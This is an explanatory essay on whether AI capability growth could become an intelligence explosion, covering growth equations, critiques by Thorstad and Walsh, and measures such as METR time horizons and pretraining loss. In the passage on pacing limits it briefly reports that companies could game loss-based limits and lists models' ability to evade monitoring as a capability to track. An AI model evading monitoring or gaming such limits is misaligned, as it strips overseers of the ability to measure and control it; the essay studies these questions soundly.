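Progress in sequencing has slowed, and the detail of living-brain scans is improving far more slowly than Kurzweil said. Progress in recording has sped up, and so has progress in mapping, where most of the growth in connectomes came in the last few years. Sensing improves roughly exponentially, but apart from sequencing before 2011, every series in the table has grown more slowly than chip performance. Forecasts that assume sensing keeps pace with computing will therefore be too optimistic.

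### Where the strongest AI systems came from

Developers built today's strongest AI systems without copying a brain or using brain scans. They first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Then they train it on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or software that has to pass tests, reinforcing whatever led to correct answers.

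The idea behind neural networks dates from the 1940s and owes nothing to better scanners. A defender of the brain-copying route could point out that the networks are named after the brain and borrow its basic design, in which many simple units pass signals to one another, but the likeness is slight. Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models on a scale from pure simulation to full emulation, and typical artificial networks are at the bottom for cell types, because they have only one, and for timing, because they do not model it. So far AI has done more for brain mapping than the reverse. Google was a partner in the fruit-fly project (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*), and mapping projects depend on AI to trace the neurons.

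In a July 2006 lecture, Kurzweil (2007) agreed that human-level AI was possible "even if we never looked at the brain at all", and he expected it to come from ordinary AI research. His 2001 essay predicted that computers would read and understand documents by the 2010s, which was only a little early. His forecast about the brain was less accurate. In the same lecture, he called it conservative to expect detailed models and simulations of the brain's different regions within twenty years, a period that ended in July 2026. Researchers have built detailed simulations of pieces of cortex, but they had to use algorithms to estimate much of the wiring. In January 2013, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013) gave Kurzweil's date for a functioning artificial brain as 2029, so that forecast is still open.

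The failure of the brain-copying route barely weakens the argument for superintelligence, because people had already written down much of the information needed to train the machines. But this supply is limited. Developers have increased the computation used to train notable models more than fourfold a year, and the amount people write does not grow that fast. Developers can get around the shortage in mathematics and code, where a machine can attempt millions of tasks and a program can check each answer in seconds, without any sensor. A program cannot check a new drug this way, because someone has to give it to patients and wait for the results.

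### Why more readings are not the same as more knowledge

In a reply to Kurzweil published by Boing Boing (2011), the neuroscientist David Linden wrote that most of the key breakthroughs in genetics had come from "stubbornly linear small science" rather than from huge data sets, and that knowledge of the brain had grown in the same linear way. His example from brain research was the Allen Brain Atlas, which shows where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain. Researchers find it very useful, but it has led to few sudden insights. Linden offers no way of counting insights, so "linear" is his impression. *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) gives a doubling time of about 20 years for "human functional complexity", but it also extrapolates another trend backwards and concludes that life is some five billion years older than the Earth.

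There are better reasons to think that knowledge grows more slowly than data. One is that averaging reduces random error only with the square root of the number of readings, so halving the error takes four times as many readings. If the number of readings doubles every two years, precision doubles only every four. If all the sensors share the same fault, extra readings do not reduce the error it causes. Another reason, which *From End to End* explains, is that each electrode in a neural recording picks up a mixture of signals from the many neurons around it, so more channels yield more usable signals only if the noise is low enough to separate them.

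Another reason is that observation alone often can't reveal causes. Suppose two neurons always fire together. The first may be driving the second, the second may be driving the first, or a third may be driving both. If all three arrangements produce the same recording, recording for ten times as long won't show which one is right. Switching off the first neuron and seeing whether the second stops firing would help. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that passive recordings of whole brains are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, so researchers also have to intervene, for instance by using light to activate or silence chosen neurons.

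Sensors cannot shorten the time an intervention takes. They can follow a thousand patients at once, but researchers must still wait five years to observe what a treatment does after five years.

Much human skill also leaves no record. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one, because the diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it. Similarly, a mechanic may hear what is wrong with an engine but never have written down how. Cheap sensors could help by recording the sound of the engine and what the mechanic does next, but not what the mechanic was thinking.

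The proposal in *Sequencing the Connectome* shows that a low price can achieve little by itself. It was to give each neuron a DNA barcode, join the barcodes of connected neurons and read the pairs with a sequencing machine. On the paper's figures, reading the pairs for a whole mouse cortex would have cost about $48,000 in 2011, and would cost less than $3,000 at 2022 prices. Yet the largest piece of mouse cortex densely mapped so far is one cubic millimetre, so the price of sequencing was evidently not the main obstacle.

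### Getting more from the same data

The best reply is that knowledge depends on interpreting data as well as collecting it. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, predicted that better tools would move neuroscience's bottleneck "from obtaining data to interpreting it", and AI might take over that interpretation. If so, progress in computing could make up for slow progress in sensing.

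Better software can extract more of the information that images already contain. In brain mapping, for example, the slow part for years was correcting the software's tracing errors by hand. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI methods have cut key error rates at least tenfold compared with earlier ones. Correction now costs about as much as taking the images, which has made it affordable to trace every neuron in a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain.

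But software can recover only what the instrument recorded. Electron microscope images reveal very little about a neuron's receptors and ion channels, which help determine how strongly it responds to a signal. A more capable model could make better guesses about them from what biologists already know, but someone would still have to do an experiment to check those guesses.

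## How a trend could turn into an explosion

The growth of computing and sensing has so far depended on human engineers, who design the chips and build the scanners but don't think any faster from one year to the next. Such a trend can continue for a century without becoming an explosion. An explosion requires a feedback loop in which each improvement speeds up work on the next.

### When the designers get faster too

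The simplest loop involves only speed. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of work that chip designers put in. Then suppose AI systems as good as the human designers take over the work and run on the chips they design. Their first doubling takes two years. After that they think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the next in six months and the next in three. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds four years, so computing speed would reach infinity four years after the AI systems take over. According to *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), Yudkowsky put the argument this way in a 1996 essay that he has since marked as obsolete.

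In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the price of computing normally halves every four years, and that it falls faster in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. If someone spends a fixed sum each year on artificial computer scientists, the falling price buys more of them, and they make the price fall faster still.

In this model, the date of infinity depends on the budget. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as all human computer scientists combined, infinity comes after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

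Solomonoff did not expect infinitely many researchers, since he wrote that infinities of this kind usually show that the equations are breaking down. But he thought a hundredfold increase was very likely within the eleven years of his middle case, and compared the effect to a century of discoveries, from relativity to the laser, arriving in a single year.

### From faster machines to cleverer ones

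A faster machine is not necessarily more intelligent. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh borrows Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he saw no reason why runaway growth in their intelligence should follow.

The example of a sped-up dog is a good objection to the idea that speed can turn a weak system into a strong one. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years, which is true but a weak argument. More relevantly, Solomonoff's loop starts with machines that already match human researchers, and a researcher who can put a hundred years into a one-year project will usually get further. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that machines might represent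 problems in more powerful ways than people do, which would improve the quality of their thinking as well as its speed.

The philosopher Chalmers calls Solomonoff's process a speed explosion and Good's an intelligence explosion, and notes that either could happen without the other. The effect is strongest when both happen. If each generation of machines needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years.

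Chalmers's argument for the intelligence explosion has three steps. First, people will build machines at least as intelligent as an average human, since the brain is itself a machine and evolution produced it without foresight. Second, these will lead to machines more intelligent than any human. Third, those will lead to machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. All three steps assume that no disaster, shortage or change of mind stops the process, and he considers a change of mind the most likely obstacle.

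The second step depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain has the same drawback, because making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thinks a machine that learns is different, because engineers can usually improve its learning method and train it for longer.

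The third step assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original. If the gain instead halves each generation, starting at 10%, infinitely many generations add only about 21% in total. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, he wrote that his argument may depend largely on this thesis and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on it.

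### Whether intelligence helps to make more intelligence

Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. His example is Alan Turing. He says the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, criticised this example in a 2022 working paper that became *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024). He objects that it comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth generation of machines. He also argues that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but still unable to design a computer.

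Chalmers reports a parody of Good's argument that a teacher put to him after a talk at Berkeley. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, because a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. AI designers may well face the first problem too, but the second limits them less because they can change the machine.

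Walsh similarly argues that a system can be good at a task without being good at getting better at it, and he considers this one of the strongest arguments against the Singularity. By 2016 neural networks had learned to recognise speech and objects very well, but this had not improved their learning methods, which people still had to improve by hard work. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence is better than people at everything, including AI research. That is true by definition, so it cannot show that a self-improvement loop would produce a superintelligence. Yampolskiy concedes that this objection is probably Walsh's strongest.

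However, the evidence behind it is out of date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists cases in which AI has found better methods for training neural networks, discovered a faster way to multiply matrices and helped write the code of new AI systems. These cases show that AI can contribute to its own improvement, but not how much difference that contribution makes to the next round of improvement.

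Walsh also asks why the human level should be special, when intelligence ranges from cockroaches through mice to people. Yampolskiy appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything that a computer can. But mice and people differ in what they can work out in a lifetime, which the thesis does not cover. The simpler answer is that humans currently do the research, and their abilities need no longer limit its pace once machines are better at it. Walsh is right that this assumes people are clever enough to build such a machine.

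### The growth equation

A standard equation shows what proportionality would have to mean for growth to explode:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent r determines how strongly capability affects its own growth. When capability doubles, the speed doubles if r is 1, rises by 41% if r is 0.5, and nearly triples if r is 1.5.

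To solve the equation, we divide both sides by A^r and add up the time that each small gain takes. Starting from A = 1, this gives

A = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

for every r except 1, and A = e^(kt) when r is 1. If r is above 1, then 1 − r is negative and the square bracket shrinks as time passes. At t = 1/((r − 1)k) it reaches zero. The outer exponent is negative as well, so A goes to infinity at that moment. The table shows what happens if k is 0.7 a year.

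| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 11 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 2.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 2,500 |
| 2.86 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 20 | 1,097 | no value |

The pattern arises because each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. With r = 0.5, every doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so growth continues at a falling percentage rate. With r = 1, every doubling takes just under a year. With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes ten months and each later one is 29% shorter than the one before, so all of them fit into 34 months. Yudkowsky's series, in which every doubling takes half as long as the last, corresponds to r = 2.

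An exponent only slightly above 1 also leads to infinity, but much later. At r = 1.05 and the same k, it takes about 29 years.

### Where the exponent comes from

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, traces recent versions of this equation to a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's theory, technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β is above zero because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

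With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential. In this theory, technology has grown exponentially only because the number of researchers grew too. Extrapolating the trend therefore means assuming that the number of researchers will keep growing.

AI could supply them. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. The number of AI researchers that a company can run is then its computing power C multiplied by A. When we put CA in place of L, the two exponents on A add up, λ from the extra researchers and 1 − β from the state of knowledge. If C stays fixed, the growth exponent is

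r = 1 + λ − β

This is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, which means λ/β is above 1. That fraction is the returns ratio, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the returns ratio is 1.6 and r is 1.3, so growth explodes. If β is 1 instead, both the ratio and r are 0.8, and growth slows. A doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce without any more hardware, but growth speeds up only if the doubled research effort then more than doubles efficiency again.

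Ord points out that this is strictly an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since it produces ever more researchers of the same ability. He regards it as a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

But ten copies of one AI researcher may be worth less than ten different people. In a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson), a reply to recent sceptics, a reader argued that each new human colleague brings new ideas and training, while copies share the same blind spots. A co-author answered that hiring also has diminishing returns, because a growing laboratory eventually has to hire weaker people, while the thousandth copy of its best engineer is as good as the first. The reader accepted this for a few copies but thought a whole company of them would be a "groupthink factory". This is a disagreement about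 λ, and if λ is low enough, r falls below 1 even when good ideas are still fairly easy to find.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

Thorstad's best evidence concerns β. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law continued only because the industry kept adding money and people. Thorstad argues that replacing the researchers with machines would not solve this problem, because the remaining discoveries are themselves harder to make.

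The figure for chips weakens the case for an explosion less than it seems to. With a doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21.5 times over the period, and each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. In Yudkowsky's series, the designers would then be twice as fast after each doubling but have 14% more work to do. The next doubling would take about 57% as long as the last, instead of 50%, and the whole series would take 4.7 years instead of four. In the growth equation, β is about 0.2 and r falls from 2 to about 1.8. The doublings would slow down only if each took more than twice as much research as the one before.

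The same arithmetic weakens part of Thorstad's case against *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's model, a machine's rate of improvement is the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one unit of improvement. If machines had doubled in capability every 18 months with constant effort, recalcitrance must have been inversely proportional to capability. Once the machines supply the effort themselves, their capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A² and reaches infinity in a finite time. Thorstad replies correctly that the effort was not constant but rose eighteen-fold. However, allowing for this only lowers the exponent to about 1.8, which still takes capability to infinity in a finite time. His other reply, that doubling the number of transistors does not double a machine's intelligence, is a stronger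 objection.

Walsh describes a more extreme kind of diminishing returns. If a machine's first improvement adds half its original intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the machine never exceeds twice its original intelligence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised the same problem against Chalmers, who replied that his argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the formal objection, but it does not show that machines will keep producing such generations.

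Yampolskiy replies with the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, whose terms shrink but whose sum grows without limit. The sum grows slowly, though, taking 83 terms to pass five and 12,367 to pass ten. If each round of improvement takes a year, that is too slow to call an explosion. Shrinking gains can add up to an explosion only if the rounds also get shorter.

### Improvement in rounds

The growth equation assumes that every tiny gain takes effect at once. In practice, engineers have to design a new chip or train a new model before they can use it to build the next one. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. He calls the length of one round of feedback the generation time.

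Whether capability grows continuously or in rounds makes a large difference to the mathematics. Under the equation dA/dt = A², with time in years, capability grows continuously from 1 to infinity in exactly one year. If engineers instead add A² once a year, capability is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite in every year. It stays finite under any rule that adds a finite amount each round, because a finite number of finite amounts cannot add up to infinity.

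Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that it happens if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. He names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many shrinking steps. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year meet it, and rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year do not.
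- Capability eventually passes every level if the rounds continue for ever. It can do so even if each round adds less than the one before, as in Yampolskiy's series.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. If the second fails, capability has a ceiling no matter how many rounds there are. If both hold, all the rounds finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

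Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, and each multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. This growth is not singular, because the total time increases without limit. In another example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. This growth is singular. But if both start at A = 1, the first process reaches a number with 620 digits in about two years and one month, while the second has reached only about 3 by then and needs another century to reach infinity. Whether growth is mathematically singular is therefore a poor guide to how dramatic it would be to live through.

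Without rounds of improvement, only a narrow range of equations, including dA/dt = A log A, produces super-exponential growth that stays finite. Such growth becomes the normal case once improvement comes in rounds. Ord observes in a footnote that Kurzweil preferred dA/dt = A log A in 2003 because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

Solomonoff's argument meets the Zeno condition, since each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. But Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Engineers may need decades to replace today's chip-making machines and months to train a new model. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but the gains soon run out if the model itself stays the same.

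A lower limit on the generation time prevents infinite speed, but not necessarily an explosion. Suppose that in Yudkowsky's series no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings take just under four years and make computing 32 times as fast. Speed then doubles every month, and five years after the start it is about 260,000 times the original speed.

Ord expects something similar to happen in four phases. At first, capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. When the generation time cannot fall further, growth is exponential again, but at the pace of machine research. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

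### What a bottleneck would leave

Thorstad makes the related objection that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up progress. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit but the remaining tenth not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Even if machines do all the thinking, somebody still has to mine materials, generate electricity and build factories. He finds it implausible that all such bottlenecks will disappear at once.

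This is a strong argument against singular growth, and probably against many rounds of super-exponential growth. But Ord warns that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change. Safety research, legislation and public understanding might not speed up with it. If the Singularity means change too fast for people to foresee or control, the most that Thorstad's example allows might be enough to cause one.

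Kirk-Giannini and Davidson base their defence on a similar distinction, between a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying, has better arguments behind it and is harder to refute. Thorstad complains that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That seems fair against the claim he is addressing, that a long period of accelerating growth will leave machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but it has less force against the much smaller claim of a tenfold speed-up. Thorstad has also softened his position, calling the growth assumptions behind the strong version "implausible" in 2022 and "undersupported" in the published paper.

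He gives a good example of why the strong version needs more than a curve that fits. In 1960, a well-known model of the world's population extrapolated its accelerating growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. The model reflected a real feedback loop. The economist Michael Kremer later found that over the past million years, population had grown faster when it was larger. He explained this by saying that more people have more ideas, which allow more people to live. The loop weakened when richer families chose to have fewer children. An AI loop could weaken in the same way if companies or governments decided not to use each gain for more AI research, the obstacle Chalmers considers most likely.

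### Whether more computing power buys more intelligence

Thorstad's remaining objections concern hardware. Transistors are becoming hard to shrink because chips overheat and the parts are already only about ten atoms wide. New factories also cost billions of dollars. Walsh adds two other limits, the speed of light and the existence of problems that no computer can solve. Such limits would eventually end an explosion, but a loop that improves software can continue on existing chips. Chalmers also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest possible intelligence.

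The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Quiggin described how exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in weather forecasting, and Thorstad cites a survey that found the same pattern in chess, Go, protein folding and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If this pattern holds, even exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in computing power.

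That is a serious problem for anyone who infers intelligence directly from hardware, as Bostrom did in the passage Thorstad criticises. It matters less for the loop in the growth equation, because running more researchers of the same ability can speed up that loop. The straight lines may also depend on the scale used to measure ability. A chess rating, for example, is the logarithm of a player's strength, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent.

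## What scale intelligence is measured on

Kurzweil treats intelligence as a quantity when he describes nonbiological intelligence as "trillions of trillions of times more powerful" than ours. The growth equation does too, because A has to be something that can double. Critics object that nobody has measured intelligence in units that make doubling meaningful. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls measuring intelligence an "extremely thorny" problem, and recent models avoid it by letting A stand for software efficiency instead. But a superintelligence is supposed to be better than human researchers, not just more efficient to run.

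### Ranks and amounts

Ranking runners by the order in which they finish a race doesn't show how far apart they were. Temperature in degrees Celsius has equal steps, but its zero is arbitrary, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Length has equal steps and a true zero, and "twice as much" is meaningful only on a scale with both.

An IQ score expresses a person's rank among other people. Test designers rank people by their results and then assign scores so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. A score of 130 means doing better than about 98% of people. Because the scores only express rank, someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. The top rank among eight billion people corresponds to about 195, so an IQ of 100 billion does not correspond to any rank.

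"A billion times smarter" therefore has no agreed meaning. It might mean thinking a billion times as fast, which would fit 32 years of thought into a second. It might also mean doing as much work as a billion people, or beating a chess opponent a billion times for every loss. These are very different machines, and the first could still have only a dog's mind, like the fast-thinking dog in Vinge's example.

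Chess at least has a well-defined scale, the Elo rating, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Ord uses it as an example of how much depends on the unit. Suppose a program gains 100 points a year on an opponent who never improves. Ignoring draws, its record looks like this:

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
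| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The points rise in a straight line, the odds rise exponentially, and the share of games won levels off in an S-curve. In the growth equation, the exponent r is 0 if A is the number of points and 1 if A is the odds. So arguing about whether r is above 1 is meaningless until both sides agree on the unit. The most useful unit for an intelligence explosion is probably the speed of AI research, since that is what the loop has to increase.

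### One score from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compiled by Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. It uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods also used to compare school pupils who sat different exams. Each AI system is assigned an ability and each test a difficulty, using the values that best fit the results. The odds of success depend on the gap between ability and difficulty, much as the odds in chess depend on the gap between two players' ratings.

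This lets us compare systems that never took the same test, but the index has no natural zero or unit. If Epoch doubled every score and added 50, the method would predict the same results, so a score of 150 doesn't mean a system is 25% more capable than one that scores 120. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as a trade-off of combining so many benchmarks, because nothing outside the tests gives the score a meaning.

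The tests also change over time. Once the best systems answer nearly every question on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them, so researchers write a harder one, usually about things that current systems do badly. The index therefore depends partly on what the test writers chose to ask.

### Ability in hours of human work

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human, not the AI system. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR put together 228 tasks, mostly in software, and timed engineers as they did them. It averaged the times of the successful attempts, but used an expert's figure for the 29% of tasks that had no usable timing. AI systems then tried each task several times,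 and a program marked the results. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which it reaches 50%. For GPT-4 that was about four minutes.

The hours in a time horizon describe the task, so doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily double an amount of ability, even though hours have a true zero. A task that takes people ten times as long is not always much harder for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks of about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR usually assumes that each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by a constant factor. Under that assumption, a steady rise in ability produces exponential growth in hours, just as a steady rise in a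 chess player's rating produces exponential growth in the odds of winning. Outside software, human time can be a poor guide to difficulty for machines. METR found that it predicted little about how AI systems would do on questions about videos.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the times people took on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers, a possible bias that was not tested.

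By 2026 the scale was also becoming too short to measure the best systems. Its longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and there are few of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. Extending the scale takes a lot of labor. If three engineers each did forty tasks of 100 hours, they would need 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person.

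### How well a model predicts text

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, so it doesn't require exam questions or records of how long tasks take people. After a model's first stage of training, researchers give it unseen text and record the probability it assigned to the actual next piece of text at each point. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. If the model always gives the right piece a probability of one in four, the loss is 2 bits per piece, and at one in two it is 1 bit. A model with a lower loss could compress the same text into less space.

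The loss is a real quantity, but it measures only how well a model predicts text. It also depends on the text used. Routine computer code is easier to predict than poetry, so two companies that use different texts can't compare their figures directly. And since no model can predict everything people write, the loss can't fall to zero, though its lowest possible value is unknown.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is Anthropic's reply, written by its chief science officer. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

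Kaplan's most important objection here is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. His other two objections are that companies under a limit could adjust their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, or could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce systems that depart from what people intended. He would track loss together with overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds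 up AI research.

### Work without an answer key

A program can test software by running it, but much of a researcher's work can't be checked this way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. In November 2026, METR tried to cover more of this work by adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, AI systems had to design new evaluations for METR, and its staff considered none of them useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

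Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to mark them. He found that time horizons at an 80% success rate, estimated from ECI scores, were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap could come from converting index scores into hours, since METR had not measured those horizons itself, but a factor of 33 is a lot to explain that way.

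Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI not improving at it. He points to fast progress even in abilities that seem very hard to check, and cites a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on such tasks. That may well be right, but estimating the lag requires a scale for measuring performance on these tasks, and such a scale is what we most lack.

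### When a measure goes to infinity

Even a measure that does reach infinity need not describe anything extraordinary. Ord's example is the average time between failures, which becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%. Suppose a machine has a fixed chance of ruining a task in each hour's worth of work:

| Chance of failure per hour | Average time between failures | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
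| 5% | 20 hours | 13.5 hours |
| 1% | 100 hours | 69 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 hours | 693 hours |
| 0% | infinite | infinite |

If a machine's failure rate fell by a steady amount each year, it would reach zero on a definite date, and the time between failures would go to infinity. Mathematically this is singular growth, but the machine would only have stopped making a particular kind of mistake. It could do that without being infinitely intelligent, just as a pocket calculator can get every sum right.

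A system's time horizon can become infinite even if the system isn't perfectly reliable. Its chance of success only has to stay above 50% however long the task is, which could happen if it usually noticed and repaired its own mistakes. Such a system would be very useful and might transform a lot of work, but it could still be limited to what a patient team of engineers can do.

### A universal scale

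Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define a scale that would apply to any agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ an environment, such as a game or a maze. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could produce, and each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight.

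Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth. Raising the reward from 0.5 to 0.6 in the 10-bit environment adds as much to the total as raising it from 0 to 1 in about a hundred 20-bit environments.

The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score can't exceed 1, and infinite intelligence is impossible by definition. If people scored 0.01, nothing could be more than a hundred times as intelligent as a person. A superintelligence is still possible, since a small difference near the top might matter enormously, such as winning 99.9% of games instead of 99%. But "a billion times smarter than a human" could be true on this scale only if humans scored less than a billionth.

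Legg and Hutter defined intelligence precisely, but researchers can only approximate their measure, and nobody knows what humans score on it. No program can compute K, the Kolmogorov complexity, for every environment. K also depends on the programming language chosen, which can greatly change the weight given to each environment.

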